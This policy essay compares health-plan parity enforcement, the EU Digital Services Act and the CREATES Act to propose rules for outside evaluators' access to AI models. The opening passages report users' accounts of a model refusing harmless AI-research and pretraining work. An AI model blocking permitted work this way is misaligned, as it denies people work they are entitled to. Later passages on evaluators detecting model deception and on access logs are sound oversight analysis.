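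Researchers described such mistakes in the comments on *Model access for third-parties* in mid-2026. A strategy researcher at the research group Forethought said that Anthropic's Fable model had blocked their work fairly often over about five days, although they were only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Another user asked about a claim that the human brain is undertrained by the standards of AI models, and the system switched them to Opus, another Anthropic model. A third said Fable refused anything involving pretraining, even for toy models.

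Another user processed about two million tokens of research on small language models, some with unusual designs, without a refusal, though they took care to use neutral language. Someone who tried to reproduce the refusal about the brain found that Fable explained the paper. The filter stopped the model only when it began writing about spiking neural networks, which imitate nerve cells, so it may have been a biology filter. The person who reported the pretraining refusals later thought that something earlier in a long conversation might have caused one of them.

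These individual reports come from a forum, where people who have been blocked are probably more likely to comment, so they can't establish how often Fable refused harmless work. They do show that users had to guess which rule had stopped them. A health plan can publish its medical-necessity criteria without endangering anyone, but publishing the exact rules of a biology filter would help attackers get around them. A developer could still tell users which type of filter had blocked a request and offer a way to appeal.

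The reasons for filtering AI research are less clear than those for filtering biology. One commenter suspected that Anthropic was more concerned about competitors than safety, but safety could also be a reason, because a model that can do AI research could help a reckless group build a dangerous system.

One commenter, when asked about special access, said that Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without its strict filters on AI research. METR, by contrast, had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. OpenAI was not necessarily more generous, because METR was evaluating an unreleased model, while the question about Fable concerned one already on sale. A METR employee was unsure how much they could say about METR's current access. Another commenter defended this discretion, arguing that news of special access could attract hackers and lead other organizations to demand the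 same access. But if evaluators keep their access secret, outsiders cannot check whether a developer judges similar requests alike.

The situation has changed since then. Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2, whose filters may work differently, and METR's embedded team has gained employee-like access.

If a developer's filters block a researcher's requests, an equal-access mandate might not help. The developer could apply the same filters to its employees, and *Model access for third-parties* points out that it might have reason to if it worries about spies or the models themselves. It could then claim to treat everyone equally, much as a health plan can apply one threshold to all illnesses and still review twice as many psychiatric conditions. But if employees could get exemptions for approved projects, outsiders could ask for exemptions under the same criteria.

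### Taking the criteria from an outside body

One remedy is to have someone other than the insurer write the criteria. Four of the states in *Wit* already required this by law for addiction treatment, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that United had violated all four laws.

| State | Criteria the law required | What United did |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | ASAM's, from August 2011 | Used its own until January 2016 |
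| Connecticut | ASAM's, or others the insurer shows are consistent with them, from October 2013 | Used its own and misled regulators about what they covered |
| Rhode Island | Criteria that "rely upon" ASAM's, from July 2015 | Used its own, which were not consistent with ASAM's |
| Texas | The state insurance department's | Used its own for some claims |

Connecticut's law gave insurers the most room to argue. United sent regulators a comparison stating that its criteria covered three lower levels of residential treatment. The court found that United knew this was false. United had hired an editor of ASAM's criteria as a consultant to compare the two sets, and had told the consultant that it did not cover those levels. Stricter wording did not guarantee compliance either. In Texas, United instructed staff in its reference tool to use the state's criteria, but a 2015 email shows that its Houston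 office had been using the company's, apparently because staff there believed parity law required this.

California went further with SB 855, a 2020 law that cites the *Wit* findings. State-regulated health plans must judge the medical necessity of all mental health and addiction treatment by generally accepted standards of care. Where the relevant nonprofit professional association has criteria, plans must use them and may not add conflicting ones. Plans must also test whether different reviewers reach the same decision on the same case, and retrain the reviewers if agreement falls below 90 percent. The law does not apply to employers' self-insured plans.

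SB 855 sets a standard of care that does not depend on how a plan treats medical patients, so a plan cannot comply by being equally strict with everyone. The disadvantage is cost. One of United's medical directors warned colleagues that ASAM's criteria would usually lead to more approvals because they were broader and more subjective. The standards come from professional associations, which are independent of insurers but represent clinicians, who earn money from treatment.

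AI evaluation has no equivalent of ASAM's criteria, and "best practice" in the EU's Code is largely whatever the leading developers accept. An independent standard could also become outdated quickly. Insurers could still use the third edition of ASAM's criteria years after its publication in 2013, but a new AI model may need different tests within months.

Older fields could supply some parts of a standard. Computer security has established practices for testing a system with the owner's permission and giving the owner time to fix a flaw before publication. Universities have committees that review hazardous biology experiments before the work begins. But neither field's practices cover how much access an evaluator needs to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

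A panel could develop that part case by case. It would need evaluators, security specialists, and scientists who work for neither evaluators nor developers. The outside scientists are needed because evaluators have an interest in broad access, just as clinicians have an interest in more treatment. The developer's sales and product staff should have no vote. The panel could publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed, so later applicants could cite earlier decisions. It could also use SB 855's consistency test by giving two groups of reviewers the same 20 requests. If they agreed on only 12, the criteria would still be too vague to enforce.

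## Proving that treatment is equal

The patients in *Wit* learned how United wrote its guidelines only through a lawsuit that took three years to reach trial. Since February 10, 2021, regulators have been able to get such information more directly, because parity law requires health plans to hand over their comparative analyses on request. An equal-access mandate for AI models would need a similar disclosure requirement, because the developer would hold almost all the records of what its staff and outsiders could do with the models.

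### What a comparative analysis contains

The 2021 amendment requires a comparative analysis of every nonquantitative treatment limitation (NQTL) that a plan applies to mental health care. The analysis must include:

- the terms of the limit, and all the mental health and medical benefits it applies to;
- the factors that led the plan to apply the limit;
- a definition of each factor, with the evidentiary standards and any other evidence behind it;
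- a comparison showing that the plan's methods for mental health care are comparable to those for medical care and no more stringent, as written and in operation;
- the plan's conclusions, including any results that suggest it is breaking the law.

Suppose a plan requires prior authorization for some in-network outpatient care. The analysis begins by listing the services that need approval. Four are medical, including sleep studies and spinal injections, and three are for mental health, including psychological testing and intensive outpatient programs.

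The plan then gives its factors, saying that it requires approval for services that are expensive and whose use is growing quickly. A regulator can't check "expensive" or "quickly", so the plan has to define them, perhaps as an average cost of at least $1,500 per course of treatment and growth of at least 10 percent a year. Its evidence is a table of claims data showing where every outpatient service falls on both measures.

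That table may reveal a problem. Suppose ten medical services and three mental health services meet both thresholds, but the plan requires approval for all three mental health services and only four of the medical ones. Perhaps it left out the other six because it pays a fixed price for them and expects little waste. This could be legitimate, but it is a third factor, so the plan has to state it and show that it considered it for mental health services too. A plan that wrote only "we apply the same factors to all benefits" would have hidden this difference and might not have noticed it.

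For the comparison as written, the plan sets its manuals side by side: the forms, deadlines, clinical criteria, reviewers' qualifications and penalties for a missing approval. For the comparison in operation, it needs records of what reviewers did, such as these invented figures:

| Measure | Medical requests | Mental health requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 4,000 | 600 |
| Median time to a decision | 1 day | 4 days |
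| Approved in full | 92% | 81% |
| Refusals overturned, among those appealed | 20% | 45% |

The lower approval rate proves little, since therapists may have requested more treatment that didn't meet the criteria. The delay is more suspicious, especially if the manual sets the same deadline for both kinds of care. The appeals are the most informative because they suggest that reviewers often refused mental health care that the plan's own criteria allowed. But patients choose which refusals to appeal, so the plan would still need to check a sample of mental health and medical files to see whether reviewers asked for the same amount of evidence in both.

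If one company runs the medical benefits and another runs the mental health benefits, each has half of the information for this table. The employer remains responsible for the whole analysis even if a contractor writes it, according to *2025 MHPAEA Report to Congress*, a summary by the law firm Vorys.

### The results since 2021

Regulators request an analysis, usually after a complaint or another sign of a violation. If the analysis lacks necessary information, they send an insufficiency letter. If they conclude that the plan is violating the law, they issue an initial determination, and the plan has 45 days to propose a correction. If the plan still fails, they issue a final determination of noncompliance. The plan must then tell all its members within seven days, and the departments name it in their report to Congress.

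The first of these reports, in January 2022, found that every analysis the regulators had reviewed was insufficient in some way when the plan first submitted it. The Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury later recalled that the second report, in July 2023, found the same.

The latest report, from February 2026, covers August 2023 to July 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Tri-Agencies Release Fourth Mental Health Parity Report to Congress* (2026) gives the report's totals, and the figures for each agency in McDermott Will & Schulte's *Mental health parity compliance continues to challenge employer health plans* (2026) add up to the same numbers. The table combines the letters sent by the Labor Department and CMS, whose reporting periods differed slightly before 2023.

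| Period | Requests | Insufficiency letters | Initial determinations | Final determinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to mid-2022 | 208 | 173 | 68 | 8 |
| Mid-2022 to July 2023 | 39 | 55 | 32 | 3 |
| August 2023 to July 2025 | 85 | 76 | 34 | 15 |

The columns count letters, and one letter can concern several limits or repeat an earlier complaint, so the last row does not show 76 failures out of 85. CMS sent 62 insufficiency letters about 43 limits. The Labor Department sent 14 letters about 32 limits, and requested analyses of 77 limits in the same two years. Cases also run from one period into the next, which is presumably why CMS issued more final determinations (10) than initial ones (9). None of the analyses CMS received in those two years was sufficient when first submitted, which is a better indication of quality than the letter counts. The Labor Department also received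 many deficient analyses, though plans often fixed them by answering further questions.

An insufficient analysis violates the duty to document, but it does not prove that patients got unequal treatment. A plan might review back surgery and psychotherapy in the same way but send the regulator only boilerplate. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, 13 of the first 15 initial determinations that CMS issued rested on insufficient analyses, and only two on limits that applied to mental health care alone. Still, a plan that cannot explain why it reviews every course of therapy may never have had a good reason. A well-written analysis may also leave out how the plan handles claims.

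The requests have nevertheless changed what plans cover. By July 2022, 104 plans, insurers and service providers had agreed to change 135 limits, which affected more than 4 million people in over 39,000 plans. Crowell & Moring notes that many plans later dropped an exclusion or other limit before the Labor Department had found their analysis insufficient. Much of the benefit seems to come from the request itself, since a plan may choose to drop a restriction rather than defend it.

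This works best for exclusions, which a plan can remove by deleting a sentence. By Vorys' count, exclusions and special limits on important treatments made up 57 percent of the Labor Department's requests in the latest period, while prior authorization made up less than 3 percent. CMS, which concentrated on prior authorization and other reviews, found that some plans reviewed psychiatric hospital stays earlier and more often than medical stays and approved fewer days at a time. All five of the Labor Department's final determinations also involved prior authorization, though most of them probably came from older requests. Fixing prior authorization means changing how reviewers work, and a regulator has to look at the reviewers' decisions to know whether their work has changed.

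### Slow answers and weak penalties

*EBSA Faced Challenges Enforcing Compliance with Mental Health Parity Laws and Requirements* (2025), an audit by the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, examines the record of EBSA, the part of the department that oversees employee benefits. EBSA gave plans 14 days to produce an analysis that the law already required them to have, and they took 26 days on average. Between February 2021 and July 2024, it sent insufficiency letters about 418 limits and got no response on 267 of them. Responses on the other 151 took an average of 102 days.

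In the 81 cases where EBSA decided whether to issue a final determination, the decision took 13 months on average. Its slowest final letter took almost three years. Officials suspected that some plans answered slowly or incompletely on purpose, because they knew they would have several chances to correct their mistakes. Other plans were unprepared, and it is hard for a regulator to tell the two groups apart.

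EBSA cannot fine a plan for violating parity, although CMS can fine the public employers' plans it oversees. The Treasury can tax a private employer $100 a day for each person affected. For a plan with 1,000 affected members, that comes to $36.5 million a year, and the employer might drop mental health coverage in response. EBSA had never referred a plan to the Treasury for this tax or formally referred an NQTL case for litigation under the 2021 amendment. Its officials preferred negotiation, which restores benefits sooner when the plan cooperates.

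Negotiation can also be very slow. In one case, a claims processor automatically refused to pay for drug tests for patients with an addiction diagnosis. It corrected this for one employer's plan but refused to do so for 30 others. EBSA could not cite the processor directly, so it requested analyses from all 30 plans and asked them to press the company to change. This took more than 20 investigators, 2,100 hours and 33 months.

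### The attempt to test results

In 2023 the three departments proposed supplementing the comparison of methods with a version of the numerical test for copayments, including its two-thirds threshold. It made exceptions for limits that followed independent clinical standards and for measures against fraud and waste. The departments received about 9,500 comments on the whole proposal.

The final rule of September 2024 dropped the numerical test but kept the idea of checking results. It required plans to collect data on how each limit affected access, such as refusal rates and use of out-of-network care. If the data suggested that a limit contributed to a material difference in access, the plan had to take reasonable action to address the difference. Such a difference would be a strong indicator of a violation, but not conclusive proof.

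The rule also required "meaningful benefits" for every mental health condition a plan covers. In each classification where the plan pays for medical care, it would have to cover at least one core treatment for the condition, if one exists. For example, a plan that covers eating disorders could no longer pay only for a diagnosis and an occasional office visit.

Plans would also have had 10 business days to produce an analysis and another 10 to answer an insufficiency letter. At employers' plans, a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act in the members' interest) had to certify the analysis. These requirements were a response to the delays and to employers who had approved a contractor's document without reading it closely.

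### The employers' case and the answer to it

The ERISA Industry Committee (ERIC), which represents large employers, sued in January 2025, arguing that the rule exceeded the departments' authority and gave plans too little time to comply. The statute's test is a comparison of a plan's terms and methods, so on this view a duty to correct unequal results goes beyond what Congress enacted. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose members are insurers, had warned that the rule could increase care that was not clinically recommended.

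Employers also disliked the rule's vagueness. It did not define how large a difference had to be to count as "material." If members waited 10 days for a dermatologist and 14 for a psychiatrist, an employer could not know in advance whether it had to act. The Business Group on Health, another employers' organization, complained to Bettelheim of uncertainty about "practical, reasonable steps to demonstrate compliance." If a national shortage of psychiatrists caused the longer wait, the employer could spend a lot of money without shortening it much.

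Defenders of the rule can reasonably argue that it was within the agencies' authority, because the 2021 amendment requires plans to show that their limits are comparable "in operation", and refusal rates and waiting times are evidence of how a limit operates. Their answer to the objection about shortages is weaker but has some merit. The rule required reasonable action, not identical waits, so an employer that had recruited therapists, raised fees and offered video appointments could defend the remaining gap. Becker's Behavioral Health reported that the American Psychiatric Association has criticized the decision to revise the rule and wants stronger enforcement.

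The best argument for outcome data is that five years of analyses had produced so many unsatisfactory documents. A consultant can improve the wording of an analysis without changing anything for patients, but a 45 percent reversal rate is much harder to improve that way. Outcome data can also mislead, because a plan could lower its refusal rate by discouraging doubtful requests before anyone files them.

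Insurers want good numbers to protect a plan, but they object when regulators treat bad numbers as a sign of a violation. The Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness, which represents companies that manage mental health benefits, asks for safe harbors in *Parity and… Building a Better Behavioral Health System* (Stollings 2026). A plan would count as complying if, for example, it expanded its network or met defined performance benchmarks. The association also wants a right of appeal before any major enforcement action. A safe harbor based on network size would reward a plan for padding its directory, unless someone checked how many of the listed therapists had appointments available.

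### Suspension without a replacement

On May 15, 2025, the U.S. Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury announced a pause in enforcement that lasts until 18 months after the court decides ERIC's lawsuit. They also encouraged states to hold off on enforcement, and promised not to treat a state that did so as failing to enforce the law. The duty to write comparative analyses remained because it comes from the statute.

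In March 2026 the departments told the court that they would substantially revise the rule instead of defending it, and propose a replacement by December 31. Their report to Congress had already changed in tone. It was 32 pages long, down from 142 for the previous one, and stressed that parity had caused employers "numerous challenges". It also noted that EBSA's extra funding for this work had run out in December 2024. A bill that Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced in June 2026 would provide new funding and give the Labor Department explicit authority to hold insurers accountable as well as employers.

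On September 8, 2026, the Labor Department issued Field Assistance Bulletin 2026-03, a memorandum to its own investigators. The bulletin creates no rights that patients or employers can enforce. *Mental health parity enforcement is live* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how the bulletin handles the department's three priorities. Investigators will concentrate on blanket exclusions that apply only to mental health care, but may look at narrower ones after complaints. Plans may keep using their own clinical guidelines for mental health care if these are comparable to the ones they use for medical care, and must show them to members who ask. For provider networks, investigators will focus on the standards for joining and how plans set fees.

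The bulletin came with a list of red flags, including slower decisions and shorter approvals for mental health care, and plans that process medical authorizations automatically but make therapists use a manual procedure. The department recommends that plans compare waiting times, network applications and the use of out-of-network care, some of the measurements the suspended rule was meant to require. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, whom Rosanes cites, read the red flags as reasons to investigate, not automatic violations. They warned that documenting a response to a red flag does not protect a plan from private lawsuits.

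The departments do not appear to have published a replacement rule by early December 2026. In October, both Rosanes and the insurers' association still described the new proposal as forthcoming. A web page dated November 30 from the National Association for Behavioral Healthcare, which represents treatment providers, links to joint comments on a "proposed rule" (NABH, 2026). But the link gives no date for the comments, and they may well concern the 2023 proposal.

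States can go further than the federal departments. A Maryland law passed in 2020 required insurers to file parity comparisons with the state's insurance regulator on fixed dates, starting in 2022, whether or not anyone had complained. A regulator that has every insurer's filing can ask why one insurer requires authorization for a service that its competitors approve automatically. A federal investigator who requests one analysis at a time cannot easily do that. However, fixed filing dates do not improve the quality of the filings, and Maryland cannot require filings from employers' self-insured plans.

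### Records of access to AI models

A mandate could require developers to write a comparative analysis for each restriction on outside evaluators. Suppose outside evaluators need a vice president's approval to fine-tune a developer's newest model, while the developer's own safety testers need only their manager's. The developer would state and define its reasons, such as the risk that someone steals the model or trains it to do harm, and give its evidence. It would then compare the written procedures and the actual decisions for the two groups. If managers approved 48 of 50 internal requests and the vice president approved 3 of 10 outside ones, the developer would have to explain the gap.

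Experience with parity law suggests that the first analyses would be poor and that arguments over their wording could last until access no longer mattered. A regulator should therefore spend less effort on the explanation and more on the underlying records. These are easier to keep in AI, because a developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can log each session automatically, whereas a health plan's reviewer can pressure a therapist over the phone and leave little trace.

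A useful log would record, for employees and outsiders alike:

- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the type of access, such as questions only, fine-tuning or activations;
- the dates of the request, the decision and the first working session;
- the computing power used;
- any refusal, and the reason for it.

The regulator would compare outside evaluators with employees who do the same kind of testing. Their approval rates could still differ because the two groups request different things. To check, the regulator could arrange for an internal tester and an outside evaluator to submit the same request through their usual channels and see what each gets.

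A developer could leave an internal model out of the log, by mistake or on purpose. The regulator could look for missing models by comparing the computing power used by all the logged models with the total the developer used to run models. If the logged models account for only 85 percent, the developer would have to explain what the other 15 percent was used for. This check would make it difficult to hide a model that does a large share of the developer's research, though it would not catch a small model that hardly anyone used.

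Logs would also miss requests that evaluators never make because they expect a refusal. They wouldn't show that an employee could ask a colleague in person why a test had failed. Evaluators should have a simple way to record requests they decided not to make, and why.

If the shared log includes every question an evaluator asks, the developer can learn what the evaluator is looking for and prepare the model for it. The log should therefore record the type of access but not the content of the tests. Developers need some protection as well, because competitors would learn a lot about their plans from a full list of internal models and the computing each one uses. An independent auditor could hold the complete log and publish only totals.

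### What evaluators may disclose

Readers of an evaluation need to know what access the evaluators had. "We found no signs of deception" is stronger evidence if the evaluators spent six weeks with the model's internal workings than if they spent four days with its answers. Every evaluation report could include a short access statement listing the model versions, dates, tools and safeguards, along with anything the evaluators requested and did not get. It should also mention any redactions and whether the conclusions depend on the missing evidence. METR's October assessment of Anthropic already did much of this, and Transluce plans to publish OpenAI's answers to its requests.

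An access statement describes only the evaluators' access, because they may not know what access the developer's own testers had. Testing parity would require a matching statement from the developer about its internal team, and the auditor who holds the log would confirm both statements.

Evaluators must also be free to publish such statements. An evaluator who is unsure what they may reveal, like the METR employee in the July 2026 discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, will tend to say nothing.

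One commenter there defended secrecy because news of special access could attract hackers, and that risk justifies some of it. Knowing who has access to an unguarded model now would help an attacker much more than knowing who had it last spring. Evaluators could therefore report the details confidentially to a regulator while they have access and publish them after it ends. The commenter also feared that other organizations would demand the same access, but that is a poor reason for secrecy under an equal-access mandate, because evaluators can claim equal treatment only if they know what their peers received. A developer that wants to avoid such claims has a strong incentive to keep access secret.

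### The dismissals at OpenAI

Logs and access statements will not explain everything, so evaluators also need to talk to employees. How freely employees can talk became a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides gave the Associated Press different accounts, reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

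OpenAI described the cause as a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

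The public accounts do not show who is right. An employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the company may legitimately protect. A company can also enforce a real confidentiality policy more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar disclosures. Parity law requires the same comparison of treatment when it looks at how a health plan operates in practice.

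The episode matters for a mandate even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can lead to a dispute over their jobs. Some will answer questions more cautiously, and access logs will not show what they left out. A mandate could reduce this uncertainty by listing in advance what employees may tell an approved evaluator and requiring the evaluator to keep trade secrets confidential. The company could not dismiss employees for disclosures on the list. If it believed someone had gone beyond the list, it would have to show an independent body what they had disclosed and what harm it could do.

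## Two access mandates closer to the AI case

Parity law regulates what a health plan pays for. It doesn't require companies to let outsiders examine their products, as an equal-access mandate for AI models would, but two other laws do. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to give researchers data. In the US, the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act of 2019 requires brand-name drug companies to sell samples to manufacturers that want to make generic copies.

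### Who can get a platform's data

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the duties itself. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) names Meta, X, TikTok and Google among the companies with designated services. Researchers may use Article 40 only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children.

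The article has separate procedures for public and non-public data. Public data is whatever appears on the platform's own pages, such as the number of likes or comments on a post (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Researchers apply to the platform for public data. They can work for a university or a nonprofit, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, be able to keep the data secure, and request only what their project needs.

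Non-public data could include records of which posts a recommendation system showed to teenagers. To qualify for access, researchers must belong to a university or similar research organization and promise to make their results available free of charge. A regulator, rather than the platform, vets them. For Meta, TikTok and X, which have their EU headquarters in Ireland, this is the Irish media regulator. *Digital Services Enforcement*, published on legalblog.ie, describes its duties. If the regulator approves a project, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.

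The platform then has 15 days to ask the regulator for a change. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. A platform worried about trade secrets cannot simply refuse, but it might offer to let researchers analyze the data on its own computers.

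### The obstacles the Commission found

The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only on October 29, 2025, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*. Enforcement so far has therefore concerned public data, where the platforms handle applications themselves.

The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. On December 5, 2025, it fined the company €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. The fine covered restrictions on researcher access, misleading verification badges and an inadequate advertising archive. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer get the data independently and that X's own procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles.

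The Commission had reached similar but preliminary conclusions about Meta and TikTok that October. It suspected that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Partial data can be worse than a refusal, because a researcher who counts posts promoting self-harm cannot tell whether a low number means that such posts are rare or that the tool left them out.

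Both companies disputed the findings, as Tar reported in *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals* (2025). Platforms have reason to be cautious, because public posts can reveal a person's health or politics, and a careless researcher could leak millions of posts. That risk could justify a demanding security check, but it does less to explain why a platform would give unreliable data to someone who has passed the check.

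Enforcement has been slow. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which covers researcher access (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X got six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). If X meets that deadline, researchers will get proper access in January 2027, more than three years after the proceedings began and two and a half years after the European Parliament elections of June 2024. X is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

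Meta's case is less settled. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made binding Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. Its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researcher access. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, described the question of researcher access as unresolved. The Commission also closed two lines of inquiry into Meta the same day, but The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) did not identify them.

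The gatekeeping of health plans has a close parallel here. All three companies had some procedure for researchers, so a regulator who checked only for a procedure would have found one. It is unclear whether researchers will do better through the route for non-public data, in which a regulator vets them. That route was only five weeks old when the Commission fined X, and a platform could still supply bad data to an approved researcher.

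### How drug companies used safety rules to refuse samples

A generic manufacturer has to show that its drug is bioequivalent to the brand-name drug, meaning that the body absorbs both at about the same rate and to the same extent. This usually requires studies comparing the two, as Coleman explains in *Overview*, a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer therefore needs a supply of the brand-name drug.

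A generic manufacturer can normally buy samples of a brand-name drug from a wholesaler. But the FDA requires special safety programs for some dangerous drugs, and the strictest ones limit who may handle the drug. Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, reaches patients only through certified pharmacies. A company selling such a drug could tell a generic manufacturer that the safety program did not allow it to supply samples. The Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* describes the concern that some companies invoked these programs improperly to keep samples from competitors.

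The objection had some basis, since volunteers in a badly run study could come to harm and the brand-name company might fear that they would sue it. But the company judging the danger also stood to lose its monopoly if the study went ahead. For a drug that earns $1 million a day, delaying a generic by a year protects up to $365 million in revenue.

The 2007 law that created the safety programs already prohibited companies from using them to block or delay generics, but it gave generic manufacturers no practical way to enforce the prohibition. The FDA could review a planned study and issue a letter stating that the study's safeguards were adequate. It aimed to send 90 percent of these letters within 60 days, according to Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020). Even after the FDA issued a letter, a brand-name company could still refuse to sell the drug to the generic manufacturer.

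### The remedy in the CREATES Act

The act took the safety decision away from the brand-name company. A generic manufacturer needs FDA authorization to obtain a drug for its study only if the drug's safety program restricts distribution. To get the authorization, it must show that the study will protect people about as well as the program does. Once the FDA agrees, the brand-name company cannot refuse to supply the drug on the grounds that the study is unsafe. The act also shields the company from liability if the generic manufacturer mishandles the drug, which removes a legitimate reason for refusing.

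The manufacturer can sue if it does not get "sufficient quantities" on "commercially reasonable, market-based terms" within 31 days of making its request or handing over the authorization, whichever is later. The bill text in a report by the US House of Representatives (2019) defines these terms partly as a nondiscriminatory price no higher than the wholesale list price. The enacted law also bars any additional conditions on the sale. Without that clause, a company could have agreed to sell and then demanded, for example, the right to approve the study's design.

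According to Arent Fox's *Congress CREATES a New Action to Combat Drug Approval Delays*, the manufacturer must prove its case in court by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each point is more likely true than not. It must show that it had any authorization it needed, asked for the samples in writing, did not receive them by the deadline, and had still not obtained enough samples on fair terms when it sued.

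The brand-name company then has three possible defenses, and has to prove the one it uses:

- neither it nor its distributors were making or marketing the drug, and none of them had access to any stock;
- its distributors were free to sell the samples and had enough available on fair terms;
- it made a proper offer in time, and the manufacturer did not accept.

If the manufacturer wins, the court orders the company to provide the samples and pay the manufacturer's legal costs, according to FDA's *Access to Product Samples*. The court also awards the manufacturer money if the company delayed without a legitimate business justification or disobeyed an earlier order. The award should be large enough to deter a repeat, but no more than the revenue the drug earned between the deadline and the delivery. If the drug earns $1 million a day and the samples arrive 200 days late, the maximum is $200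 million.

### Evidence on whether it worked

Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorizations and denied only two. So an expert regulator nearly always found that a manufacturer could study a restricted drug safely. This casts doubt on blanket refusals, though manufacturers with poor safety plans may not have applied, or may have improved their plans before the FDA decided.

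The first lawsuit under the act ended quickly. Teva, a large generic manufacturer, sued Amicus Therapeutics for samples of Galafold, which treats Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. Teva dropped the suit once Amicus agreed to supply the quantities it wanted. Pink Sheet called this a success for the law that left some questions unanswered. That is a fair assessment, because a settlement gives other companies no ruling to rely on.

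These results are encouraging, but they do not show how many manufacturers received samples, how much sooner generics reached patients, or how often companies supplied samples just to avoid a lawsuit. The FDA has also taken down its public list of drugs for which it had received inquiries about access to samples, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether such disputes have become rarer.

### Admission, proof and delay

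The table compares the two laws with parity law on the points that matter most for a company inclined to resist.

| | Parity law | DSA, Article 40 | CREATES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on admission | The health plan | The platform for public data, a regulator for non-public data | The FDA for drugs with restricted distribution; other drugs need no approval |
| Who has to prove what | The plan must document that its limits are comparable, and the regulator must find the fault | Researchers must show that they qualify, and the Commission must establish a breach | The manufacturer must prove a short list of facts, and the company must prove any defense |
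| What delay costs the company | Usually nothing, since the Labor Department cannot fine employers' plans | Nothing until a decision, then a fine of up to 6 percent of yearly worldwide revenue | Up to all of the drug's revenue since the deadline |

The CREATES Act and parity law differ more in their burden of proof than the table shows. A generic manufacturer already has nearly all the evidence it needs: its letter, the receipt, the authorization and the date. It does not have to find out why the brand-name company refused or how that company treats anyone else. A patient who suspects a parity violation, by contrast, needs records that the plan keeps. In the CREATES Act, Congress replaced the question of whether a refusal was reasonable with questions that are almost as easy to check as a copayment.

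Researchers under the DSA are in a weaker position than generic manufacturers. According to Peers, the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves, so if a platform turns a researcher away, the researcher may have to wait for the Commission to act. The Commission has many other complaints about the same companies, and it can settle some of them while researchers wait, as it did with Meta.

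Delay also costs a platform less than the maximum fine implies. X paid no penalty during the two-year investigation. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Elon Musk's other businesses. The Commission can add daily penalties only after a company ignores a decision, whereas under the CREATES Act the possible award grows every day from the first missed deadline.

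### Where platform data and drug samples differ from AI models

Article 40 now covers an AI product. Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the extra duties begin four months after a designation. Researchers could use Article 40 to ask how often ChatGPT gives people wrong information about an election. But the article entitles them to data about a service that Europeans use, and it would be a stretch to read that as a right to fine-tune the model or switch off its safeguards. An unreleased model is not part of the service. The risks also differ, because the main danger of sharing platform data is a breach of privacy, whereas a person with an unguarded model could use it to attack a computer network. Finally, Article 40 gives researchers the data their project needs, even if the platform's own analysts can see much more.

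The CREATES Act resembles an equal-access mandate more closely, because a company holds a product that outsiders need to test and can cite safety as a reason to refuse. But a generic manufacturer can test the pills in its own laboratory and needs nothing further from the company. The nearest AI equivalent would be a copy of the weights, which a thief could duplicate without limit. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers depends on the developer every day, and one court order cannot guarantee months of cooperation. A small nonprofit is also less able to pay for a lawsuit than a generic manufacturer like Teva.

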